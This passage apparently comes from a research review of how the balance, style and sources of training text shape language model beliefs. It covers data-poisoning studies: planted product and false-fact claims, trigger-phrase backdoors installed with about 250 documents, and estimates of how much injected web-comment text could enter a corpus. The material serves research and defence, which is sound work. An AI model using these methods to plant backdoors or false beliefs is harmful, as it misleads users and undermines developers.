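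Some facts were much easier to overturn than others, and these tended to be the same facts across model sizes, ratios and learning rates. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialized or time-specific ones. This is odd, because one would expect the facts a model has seen most often to be the hardest to overturn. The pattern may not hold more widely, since the test covered only 52 facts. The change carried over only partly to Russian, where the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of the lost correct answers became unclear instead of false.

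These results probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary pretraining, where any one dispute is a tiny part of each batch. Here the models trained only on a few dozen facts, repeated over and over. They also became much worse at a test of common sense, and late in training their explanations of the false answers broke down into repetition. This general damage may explain why they lost some of the correct answers.

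A model also tends to hold a false claim less firmly the more the claim conflicts with the rest of what the model has learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 invented documents supporting one false claim, mixed with an equal number of web pages. When the claim was plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, the model usually maintained it after a second model argued against it. It held the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law much less firmly. The model used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

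### Formal writing wins more often

Two versions of a claim can be equally common and consistent but differ in style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two biographies that conflicted on every detail. Each biography appeared in five wordings, all in one style. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on both, they checked which biography's facts the model assigned higher probability.

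| Styles compared | How often the first style's facts won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

Each person had only one rival version, so the problem of divided probability doesn't arise. When Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper version 64.8% of the time, so it was not simply favouring text that resembled the test sentences. The preference varied a good deal between models. Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3% of comparisons, and smaller versions had a weaker preference.

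Li and colleagues think models learn to favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they gave the model extra biographies in a neutral style that supported one version or the other. When novels and newspapers received equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When the neutral text agreed with novels nine times out of ten, the model came to favour novels, even for people it had no extra text about. A style can evidently gain or lose influence depending on how often other documents agree with it. These experiments used fine-tuning on invented people, so they show how such a preference can change but don't prove that pretraining produced it the same way.

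### Sources with a track record

The same thing happens with named sources. Li and colleagues began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. At first, when the versions from two groups of newspapers had equal support, the model favored each group equally often. The more often the neutral text agreed with one group, the more weight the model gave to that group's reports about other people. This happened even when the only way to tell the groups apart was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

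*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which two news sources gave conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots. The training data also contained examples of some chatbots' behavior, and one source's descriptions matched 75%, 90% or 100% of these examples. For chatbots without examples, the model repeated the description from the more reliable source.

A source's record can also change how much a model learns from it later. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a model on statements about who each string stood for. Statements with one tag always agreed with the other training data, and statements with a second tag never did. The model then trained on new statements, some with each tag, that it couldn't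 check against other data. It absorbed more from those with the reliable tag. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues report one result that complicates this picture, which they could not explain. When they asked the model directly whom a string stood for, it answered better from statements with a tag it had never seen before than from statements with the reliable tag. On that test, at least, a bad record seems to have hurt a source more than a good record helped.

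Repetition can outweigh a source's apparent credibility, at least when the conflicting statements are in the prompt and not in the training data. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the statement from the less credible source could reverse that preference.

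### Groups of sources that agree with one another

No source covers every subject, so a model needs some way to apply what it has learned about one source to another. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models form "personas", which are groups of sources that write alike and tend to agree. A question phrased like a medical textbook would then get an answer typical of textbooks, and one phrased like a conspiracy forum would get an answer typical of the forum.

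Researchers trained a small model on equations with four invented arithmetic symbols, each of which had a correct meaning and an incorrect one (addition and subtraction, for example). Every equation began with the name of its speaker. In one setup, two speakers nearly always used the correct meanings of all four symbols and a third nearly always used the incorrect ones. The model also saw new speakers who used only three of the symbols. If a new speaker was right about all three, the model gave the correct meaning of the fourth a high probability. In another setup, the three original speakers were each right about a different pair of symbols. The model then treated the most reliable new speaker as wrong about the fourth symbol, apparently because that speaker most resembled an original speaker who was wrong about it.

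Joshi and colleagues found signs of the same grouping in Alpaca, an assistant based on Llama. They fine-tuned it on true answers to questions about common misconceptions, and its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. But many of the questions contain a false assumption, and the model may partly have learned to answer "no". On a different set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

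If pretraining works this way, a model's likelihood of adopting a claim depends on the other claims in the same documents. A thousand documents that are otherwise accurate would influence the model more than a thousand that are wrong about everything else. Nobody has tested this at the scale of a real pretraining corpus.

### Both versions remain in the model

A model that gives one answer may still represent the contradictory one internally. Joshi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read answers from the internal state of their arithmetic model. The classifiers could recover both the correct and the incorrect answer far better than an unrelated one, whichever speaker the equation named. The model seems to compute both answers and then select one.

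In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for the point at which larger models make this selection. They trained four open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that contradicted the first on one detail. They compared each model with a copy that had not been trained on the contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence in an answer rose steadily in both versions until about layer 40. After that, it kept rising in the copy but fell in the model trained on the contradictions. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers.

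Pham and colleagues could often change the answer by strengthening the parts of the network (attention heads) that contributed most to the version the model had not chosen. Strengthening 30 of these heads switched between 84% and 99% of answers about invented people, depending on the model. For real people and events, the figure was between 48% and 78%, perhaps because pretraining had already tied these names to much other text. The researchers found no single mechanism that settles every conflict. Their results suggest that separate parts of the network hold the two versions, and that the answer depends on which version the prompt activates more strongly.

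This is another reason to measure a stance over many prompts. If both versions remain available, a model with a 70:30 split could give the minority answer quite reliably when a question uses the minority's vocabulary. The on-topic share would then describe the model's average answer better than its answer to any particular person.

### Text that says a claim is false

Each document discussed so far has supported one side, but real corpora also contain fact-checks, novels and quotations, which state a claim without endorsing it. In fine-tuning, a clear label often doesn't cancel the claim's effect, a failure researchers call negation neglect. For example, a model trained on documents that say at the beginning and end that their content is fiction can still assert that content as fact.

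The training objective may explain this. The model is still trained to predict every word of the claim between the two notices, and a later question about the subject comes without any notice. Fact-checks may not work the same way, since they usually argue against the claim throughout and also state the correct version. Still, someone who counts every debunking article as text against the claim may overestimate how much such text influences the model.

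Hedged wording also makes counting harder, especially if a language model does it. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took false climate claims that three models had correctly marked as false and rewrote them to sound uncertain. The models stopped marking about a quarter of the rewritten claims as false, and about half of those that used wordings such as "it is believed that". That is partly reasonable, because such a sentence is true if people do believe the claim. But a model could count the same claim on different sides depending on its phrasing.

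### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Nearly all of these experiments use questions that have a correct answer. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with facts most experts in the field accept, and Krestnikov's program can check every solution. No comparable standard exists for whether 16-year-olds should vote. Pham and colleagues tested their models on DynamicQA, a dataset that separates facts that stay fixed, facts that change over time and "disputable" facts that depend on viewpoint. They report that earlier work with this dataset found models less certain about the disputable facts.

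In a dispute about values, neither side has the advantage of being correct. Even in mathematics, that advantage was modest and appeared mainly when the errors followed no pattern. Supporters and opponents of a lower voting age each repeat a fairly stable set of arguments, so the most similar experiment is the one in which the errors followed a consistent false rule. Models in that experiment stayed near the ratio in the text. Each side's share of the text on a topic should therefore be a better guide to a model's stance on values than on facts. This is an inference, since none of these experiments trained a model on opposing values.

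Style and source could still shift the result. Li and colleagues' results with biographies suggest that if newspaper editorials mostly oppose a lower voting age and social media posts mostly support it, the opponents might get more weight than their share of the text. The opponents also all want to keep the age at 18, while people who want a change may propose 16, 17 or a trial in local elections. A model that always gives the most probable answer could then favour 18 even if most of the text supports some kind of change.

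Many public disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value. Whether a tax cut pays for itself is a factual question, and a false answer may conflict with budget figures elsewhere in the corpus. But budget data cannot settle whether the government should cut taxes anyway, because that depends on values. A model could have a well-supported answer to the first question while its answer to the second depends mostly on who wrote more, and in what style.

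## Experiments that plant a claim in training data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers controlled nearly all the text about a subject in the model's training data. To find out what a small amount of text does in an ordinary corpus, they can add documents favouring one side to web text that already covers the subject. They then train one model on the mixture and another without the added documents, and compare the two. Adding documents in this way is called poisoning, and security researchers study it mainly as an attack. The results also bear on text that nobody planted, since the training program processes planted documents in the same way as any others.

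Some experiments plant a claim, such as that Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus, and this can affect any answer about the subject. Others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. The smallest percentages of planted text in this literature come mostly from backdoor experiments, and planting a contested claim may take much more text.

### What 0.1% and 0.001% refer to

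Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first experiments that poisoned pretraining and then checked whether the effect survived post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an open corpus. The claims they planted were 100 comparisons. Fifty were between competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and they chose which product to favour at random. The other fifty were factual and always favoured the wrong answer, for instance that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, they had 50 questions with answers, and they put 40 in the corpus and used the other 10 as a test. The planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus.

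After the models were post-trained, the researchers compared the probabilities of answers favouring the planted side and the other side. On both products and facts, models trained on the planted text chose the planted side more often than models trained without it. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both states.

The 0.1% covers 100 claims, though. If the planted text was divided equally, each claim had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues did not test a lower rate, so their result doesn't show how little text is enough.

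The paper's well-known result at 0.001% is for a backdoor, in which planted documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This was the strongest of the attacks, so the researchers used it to test how little planted text would work. The backdoor clearly worked and survived post-training at 0.001% of the corpus, and it worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. All of the planted text was for this one behaviour, so 0.001% again comes to a million tokens. The hundredfold gap between the paper's percentages for claims and for the backdoor is therefore weak evidence on whether a backdoor needs less text than a claim.

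In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues tested false medical information at a similarly low rate. They planted it in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by AHRQ, a US health agency. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8% under adversarial prompts. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. The review doesn't give the starting rate of harmful completions, which makes it hard to judge how much the increase matters in practice. Even so, the result is evidence that a very small share of false text can measurably affect what a model says about a subject that the rest of the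 corpus covers.

### How 250 documents install a backdoor

A percentage is a good measure of the planted text needed only if that amount grows in proportion to the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether it does, using the gibberish backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model read over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus and repeated every combination three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of ordinary text, for a total of 72 models.

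The measure of success was the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 already means visibly garbled output. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor did not work at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

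The number needed varied somewhat. In the charts Anthropic published about the work, which it did with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the two largest models started to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 planted documents. The smallest needed roughly 150 to 250, and with 250 documents in total, its backdoor was weaker than those of the other models. If anything, the larger models needed slightly fewer documents, although those documents made up a much smaller share of their training data.

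The runs with half and double the ordinary text isolate the effect of corpus size because the model stays the same. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of planted documents in each. In memorization experiments, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that text inserted the same number of times was memorized less strongly in a corpus five times larger. The difference may be because all 250 documents teach the same simple rule, while each passage or biography that Wei and colleagues inserted had its own details for the model to store.

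Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of planted text from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The model needed more planted examples when they packed many into the same training batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the backdoor.

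### Why a trigger has no competition

In these experiments, the trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents and is always followed by gibberish. In terms of the toy calculation about the fire, all the text after the trigger is on one side. A model that matches frequencies will therefore give gibberish a probability close to 1 after the trigger, no matter how much other text is in the corpus. There only need to be enough planted documents for the model to learn the pattern.

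Suppose instead that the 250 documents support one side of a real dispute, and that one in every 10,000 ordinary documents supports the other side. In a corpus of 10 million documents, 1,000 would support the other side, so the planted documents would make up 20% of those on the topic. In a corpus of 200 million, 20,000 would support the other side, and the planted share would fall to 1.2%. Keeping it at 20% would take 5,000 planted documents. If frequency matching holds, the number needed for a contested claim should therefore grow in proportion to the corpus, while the number needed for a backdoor stays the same.

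Ordinary text can help a backdoor by teaching the model how to behave without the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows this with an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, some of which carry a trigger and the wrong label "7". A classifier trained only on the mislabelled digits learns to answer "7" on the same kinds of digit with or without the trigger. Adding clean, correctly labelled digits corrects the error on images without the trigger but not on images with it. The experiment still needed a minimum number of mislabelled digits, however many clean ones the researchers added. The clean digits don't contradict what the classifier has learned about the trigger, whereas an article that defends Airbus contradicts one that favours Boeing.

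A claim about an obscure subject may face as little competition as a trigger does. If hardly anyone has written about a small company or a new chemical, 250 documents could make up nearly all of the text about it. Something similar could happen with a loaded term that only one side of a dispute uses, since nearly all the text that follows the term in the corpus would come from that side. For subjects that many people write about, the backdoor results show that a model can learn from a few hundred documents, but not how much those documents would influence it when thousands of others disagree. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

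### Small shares of text about companies

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences between companies that are also discussed elsewhere in the corpus. They used three pairs from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short texts, each a question with an answer that favoured the chosen company for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 of these in the training data, repeating them as needed to reach the intended share, and used the other 20 as a test.

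They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens, and every model received text about only one pair of companies. In the test, the researchers compared the probability of an answer favouring the chosen company with that of the same answer with the two names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. These are the scores of the base models, averaged over the three pairs:

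| Parameters | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 73.3% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 63.2% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |

Even one planted token in 100,000 moved every model toward the chosen company. Instruction tuning later removed much of the shift, especially in the larger models. The planted texts in this table are written as conversations between a user and an assistant, but at a share of 0.1%, plain text without speaker labels moved the base models by 17.4 to 19.6 points, about as much as the conversations did.

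In Graf and colleagues' experiments on base models, when planted text makes up 0.001% of the corpus, the shift from the unpoisoned model grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Corpus share alone can't explain this growth, because every model had the same share of planted text. At 0.1%, the shift is 18.6 to 20.7 points, which fits the paper's description of the effect as roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at the higher rates.

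### The same results by absolute count

The larger models also read more text, so the same percentage gave them more planted tokens. For each run,

planted tokens = corpus share × 40 × parameters.

A 0.001% share of the corpus is 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The table below orders all fifteen results by the number of planted tokens. It was calculated for this report from the published figures, because Graf and colleagues report them only by share and model size. The shift is the difference in score from a model of the same size trained without planted text.

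| Planted tokens | Corpus share | Parameters | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.001% | 65 million | 3.0 |
| 60,000 | 0.001% | 150 million | 4.7 |
| 104,000 | 0.001% | 260 million | 6.5 |
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 0.01% | 150 million | 16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 0.01% | 260 million | 15.1 |
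| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | 18.6 |
| 2.84 million | 0.01% | 709 million | 17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 0.01% | 1.3 billion | 18.7 |
| 6 million | 0.1% | 150 million | 20.1 |
| 10.4 million | 0.1% | 260 million | 19.6 |
| 28.4 million | 0.1% | 709 million | 20.7 |
| 52 million | 0.1% | 1.3 billion | 19.0 |

The shift rises almost steadily with the number of planted tokens, even where their share of the corpus rises or falls tenfold from one row to the next. The smallest model shifted 9.5 points after 260,000 planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model shifted 11.1 points after 284,000, although the planted text was a tenth as large a share of its corpus.

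Other comparisons fit less well. The largest model shifted 11.2 points with 520,000 planted tokens, while the 150-million-parameter model shifted 16.0 points with 600,000. The table contains four such pairs, in which the token counts are similar but the shares differ tenfold. In three of them, the run with the higher share shifted more, but two of those differences are below 1.5 points. Graf and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, so differences this small could be noise.

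A rough calculation can test whether only the count matters. Raising the share from 0.001% to 0.01% for a model of fixed size multiplies the count by ten and adds 8.1 points on average. At that rate, multiplying the count by twenty should add about 8.1 × log₁₀ 20, or 10.5 points. Going from the smallest to the largest model at a fixed share multiplies the count by twenty, and it adds 8.2 points at 0.001% and 9.2 points at 0.01%. These gains are somewhat smaller than expected if only the count mattered, but far above the zero expected if only corpus share mattered.

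On-topic share can't explain the growth either. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much of their corpus is about these companies, but the ordinary text for every model came from the same web dataset. A model trained on twenty times as much of this text should also get about twenty times as many ordinary articles about Boeing and Airbus, so the on-topic share should stay about the same down each column of the first table. Yet the shift grows in two of the three columns. This fits the earlier finding that a model needs a certain number of exposures to a claim before it can reproduce it, whatever the split between the two sides.

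The larger models might also be better at picking up planted text. Parameters and planted tokens rise together down each column, so these data can't separate their effects. The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Chang and colleagues found that the larger model gained more from each exposure. Zhang and colleagues kept the share and count of planted text the same for every model size and saw no clear pattern with size when they planted claims, but they measured this only after post-training. Training models of one size on corpora of several sizes, with the same planted text, would settle the question. Souly and colleagues did this for a backdoor, but none of these studies did it for a contested claim.

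The planted text was also unusually repetitive. The 40 texts for each pair were about 50 tokens long, or some 2,000 tokens in total. The model would have trained on each text about 13 times in the run with the least planted text and about 26,000 times in the run with the most. The table therefore shows the effect of repeating the same 40 texts more often. Forty thousand different articles could have a stronger effect, or one that levels off later.

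Above roughly 2.6 million tokens, more repetition barely changed the scores. For the largest model, increasing the share of planted text from 0.01% to 0.1% raised the score by only 0.3 points. All scores in this range are close to 72%, and it isn't clear why they level off there. If planted text outnumbered the ordinary comparisons of the two companies, frequency matching would predict a score closer to 100%. The models may have memorized the 40 texts without forming a general preference that carries over to the 20 test questions. The average could also hide differences between the pairs, such as two shifting a lot and the third hardly at all.

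A preference between Boeing and Airbus is only mildly contested. Without planted text, the models' preference was close to 50%, so the new text didn't have to overcome a strong lean the other way. A claim that most of the corpus rejects may be harder to establish. For example, the models of Churina and colleagues rarely gave the false version of a well-known fact when that version made up only a tenth of the new text.

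### A false story about bushfires

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested what a model writes in answer to an open question, which a comparison of two ready-made answers doesn't show. It used a real dispute about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people for a range of fire offences, and had charged 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Facebook posts at the time misreported this as 183 arrests for arson.

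The researchers further trained copies of a finished Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one copy on the false posts, one on corrected versions of the same posts, and one on neutral text. They ran each training three times and asked every resulting model for 12 pieces of writing, such as summaries and public briefings. None of the requests contained the false claim, and ten of the 12 did not mention arson. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, 3 of 36 from those trained on the corrected posts, and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral text.

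Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu therefore rewrote the passages to vary the number and the wording separately, and trained new models on each combination.

| Wording of the passages | Number in the passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
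| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the story from the wording, whether or not the number was right. Checking figures is therefore not enough to measure a model's stance, because a framing can spread through word choice even when every figure in the text is correct. Searching the models' answers for the inflated number would have missed more than half of the false answers.

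The false posts totaled only 4,500 tokens, about a sixth of the smallest amount in the experiments with companies. But they made up 1.76% of a very short training run and were among the last text the model was trained on. In similar runs by Churina and colleagues, entirely false text caused a shift after about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 per fact. Counts from such short runs don't carry over to pretraining, where the model has much more time to forget a claim and trains on much more text about other subjects. But they do show that the absolute count can't predict the effect unless we also know when and how the model was trained on the text. The bushfire results also vary a good deal, with the three models trained on false posts making the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers.

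### A planted answer can fail to spread

In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu tested how models use a planted claim in a different task. They trained eight models on statements about capital cities, including false ones such as that Berlin is the capital of France. They then used a simple program to ask each model a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four listed cities, and to pick one city out of eight based on the answers.

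In direct comparisons of the two answers, the models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the guessing game, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. A direct comparison can therefore greatly overstate how much a planted claim affects a model's other work. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both relied on direct comparisons, so the shifts they measured may also overstate the effect on longer answers.

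The direct test can also miss an effect. In some runs, Qwen's smallest model still gave the true capital a higher probability for nearly half of the countries, but its average margin for those countries had shrunk almost to zero, from 18.4 units of log probability per token to 0.15. The model was already making more mistakes about these countries in the game.

The same experiment is a small test of on-topic share. The training text for the two smallest models contained 465 true statements about each country's capital. With 500 false statements added, the false version made up 52% of the new text about that capital, and each model favoured it in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 added, the false version made up 68%, and both models favoured it every time. This is roughly what frequency matching predicts. The false text made up more than a fifth of all tokens in these runs, so every model had ample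 chance to learn both versions, and the balance between them could determine which one the model favoured.

### How much planted text could reach a corpus

These researchers all put the text into the training data themselves, so their experiments don't test whether an outsider could get a chosen message into 0.01% or even 0.001% of a real corpus. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text at the moment developers copy it, which would affect up to 0.27% of the corpus used in their experiments.

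Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13% of web documents could carry an inserted visitor comment into a training corpus. They sampled 181,857 stored pages, without posting anything on real sites, and found that 3.4% had comments. They then estimated how often an inserted comment would remain after a crawler had collected the page and a developer had processed it. For comparison, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus on which they based the estimate. The 0.13% estimate could be too high, since many sites block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a stored page. Commercial developers may also process their data differently.

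This 0.13% can't be compared directly with the 0.1% in the experiments, because it is a share of documents rather than tokens. The comments in the estimate averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If a typical page has 1,000 tokens, a comment makes up 5% of it, and comments on every eligible page would make up about 0.0065% of the corpus's tokens. That is between the two lower rates that Graf and colleagues tested. In a corpus the size of CulturaX, which has 6.3 trillion tokens, it would be about 400 million tokens, nearly eight times as many as they planted in any training run. If the effect depends only on the amount of planted text, far fewer comments could shift a large model, but if it depends on the balance with competing text, it would vary with how much other text about the subject is on the web.

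## What real corpora contain and how model stances follow it

Experiments with planted text show what a chosen amount of text can do, but not how much one-sided text the web already contains or whether ordinary models lean the same way. To study these questions, researchers have sampled real corpora, labelled documents by the side they take, and compared the balance with models' answers. Most of this work is observational, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the planting experiments, but it covers real political disputes and the amounts of text people have actually written about them.

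### How much of a corpus is political

Ceron and colleagues sampled four corpora used to pretrain three open models. Dolma 3 and the smaller, more heavily filtered Dolmino 3 went into Olmo 3, RefinedWeb into Falcon 2, and the Pile into Pythia. After excluding code, mathematics and text in other languages, they had between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents per corpus. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

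| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

On average, 5.4% of the documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. The difference was only 1.2% to 2.7% of the sample, but left-leaning documents made up 62% to 72% of those that took a side.

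The labels contain errors that probably hide some of the imbalance. On news articles labelled by experts, the method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it labelled most of the rest neutral. The labels also follow the American party divide, because the instructions equated "left" with Democratic or progressive views. A document that a European reader would call centrist might therefore count as left-leaning.

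As a second check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from well-known American news sites. In the three corpora that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left.

### Comparing a corpus with a model, policy by policy

A left–right count can't show whether a model's position on migration follows the text about migration. Ceron and colleagues therefore had a language model label whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, including a larger welfare state, free markets and limits on immigration. A corpus's score for a policy is

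stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* documents support the policy and *O* oppose it. Documents that take no position drop out. RefinedWeb had 839 documents in favour of stronger environmental protection and 217 against, which gives a score of 0.59. This is the on-topic share on a scale from −1 to 1, since 839 is 79% of the documents that took a position. For "law and order" policies, with 705 documents in favour and 919 against, the score was −0.13.

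The model scores use the same scale and come from the models' sampled answers to statements about each policy. Ceron and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means they lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairings and 0.84 across the four that involve pretraining corpora. The other three involve post-training data.

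| Model | Pretraining corpus | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The intervals are wide because each correlation has only eight points, one per policy, however many documents and answers lie behind each point. The usual approximation converts a correlation *r* to

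*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* points. With eight points, the standard error is 0.45. For Falcon 2, *z* is 1.38, so its 95% range runs from 0.50 to 2.25, and converting back gives correlations from 0.46 to 0.98. With 80 policies and the same correlation, the interval would be 0.82 to 0.92. Ceron and colleagues call most of their intervals tight, which seems generous. The data do support a positive relation, but it could be moderate or nearly perfect.

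Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant. Its interval includes zero but also correlations above 0.9, so the result doesn't rule out a strong relationship between Pythia's stances and its corpus. Ceron and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to invalid answers. Pythia is a base model with no training in following instructions, and many of its answers counted as neither agreement nor disagreement.

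### What the correlation leaves open

Frequency matching predicts that the model's scores will equal the corpus's scores, not just correlate with them. The correlation would still be 1 if the model's scores were all half the size of the corpus's, or all larger by the same factor. The result therefore fits frequency matching but doesn't test it closely.

It also says little about whether each model follows its own corpus in particular, because the corpora resemble one another. Their scores correlate at 0.96 on average. If Falcon 2 correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, and RefinedWeb correlates at 0.956 with Dolma 3, then Falcon 2's correlation with Dolma 3 must be at least

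0.88 × 0.956 − √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.956²)) ≈ 0.70,

although Falcon 2's developers didn't train it on Dolma 3. To tell whether a model follows its own corpus, researchers would need models trained on corpora with clearly different political leanings.

Ceron and colleagues warn that a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would shift the model proportionally. A base model learns only from its corpus, so in a broad sense its stances must come from there, but it is unclear which text produces them. A model might generate text opposing limits on immigration because most documents about immigration oppose them. Or it might have learned that text resembling the question usually comes from writers with progressive views, and reproduce those views on every policy. This second explanation is close to the "personas" that Joshi and colleagues proposed, and would produce a similar correlation.

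Ceron and colleagues see one sign of a link between corpora and models on individual policies: the stance on "law and order" is weak both in the corpora and in most of the models. But by their counts, documents about limits on immigration are closer to an even split than those about law and order in RefinedWeb and the Pile.

### Court cases and other topics

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. Political scientists had already asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. In a case about whether states could ban religious gatherings during the pandemic, 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats sided with the Court. The researchers could use these survey answers to compare each model with the public as well as with its corpus.

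The researchers searched for documents by keyword. For a case about execution by lethal injection, the search found 206 documents in Dolma, an earlier version of the corpus behind Olmo 3. A Llama model rated how far each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5. On a sample of 80 documents, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings. The researchers also sampled 30 answers per case from each of eight assistants.

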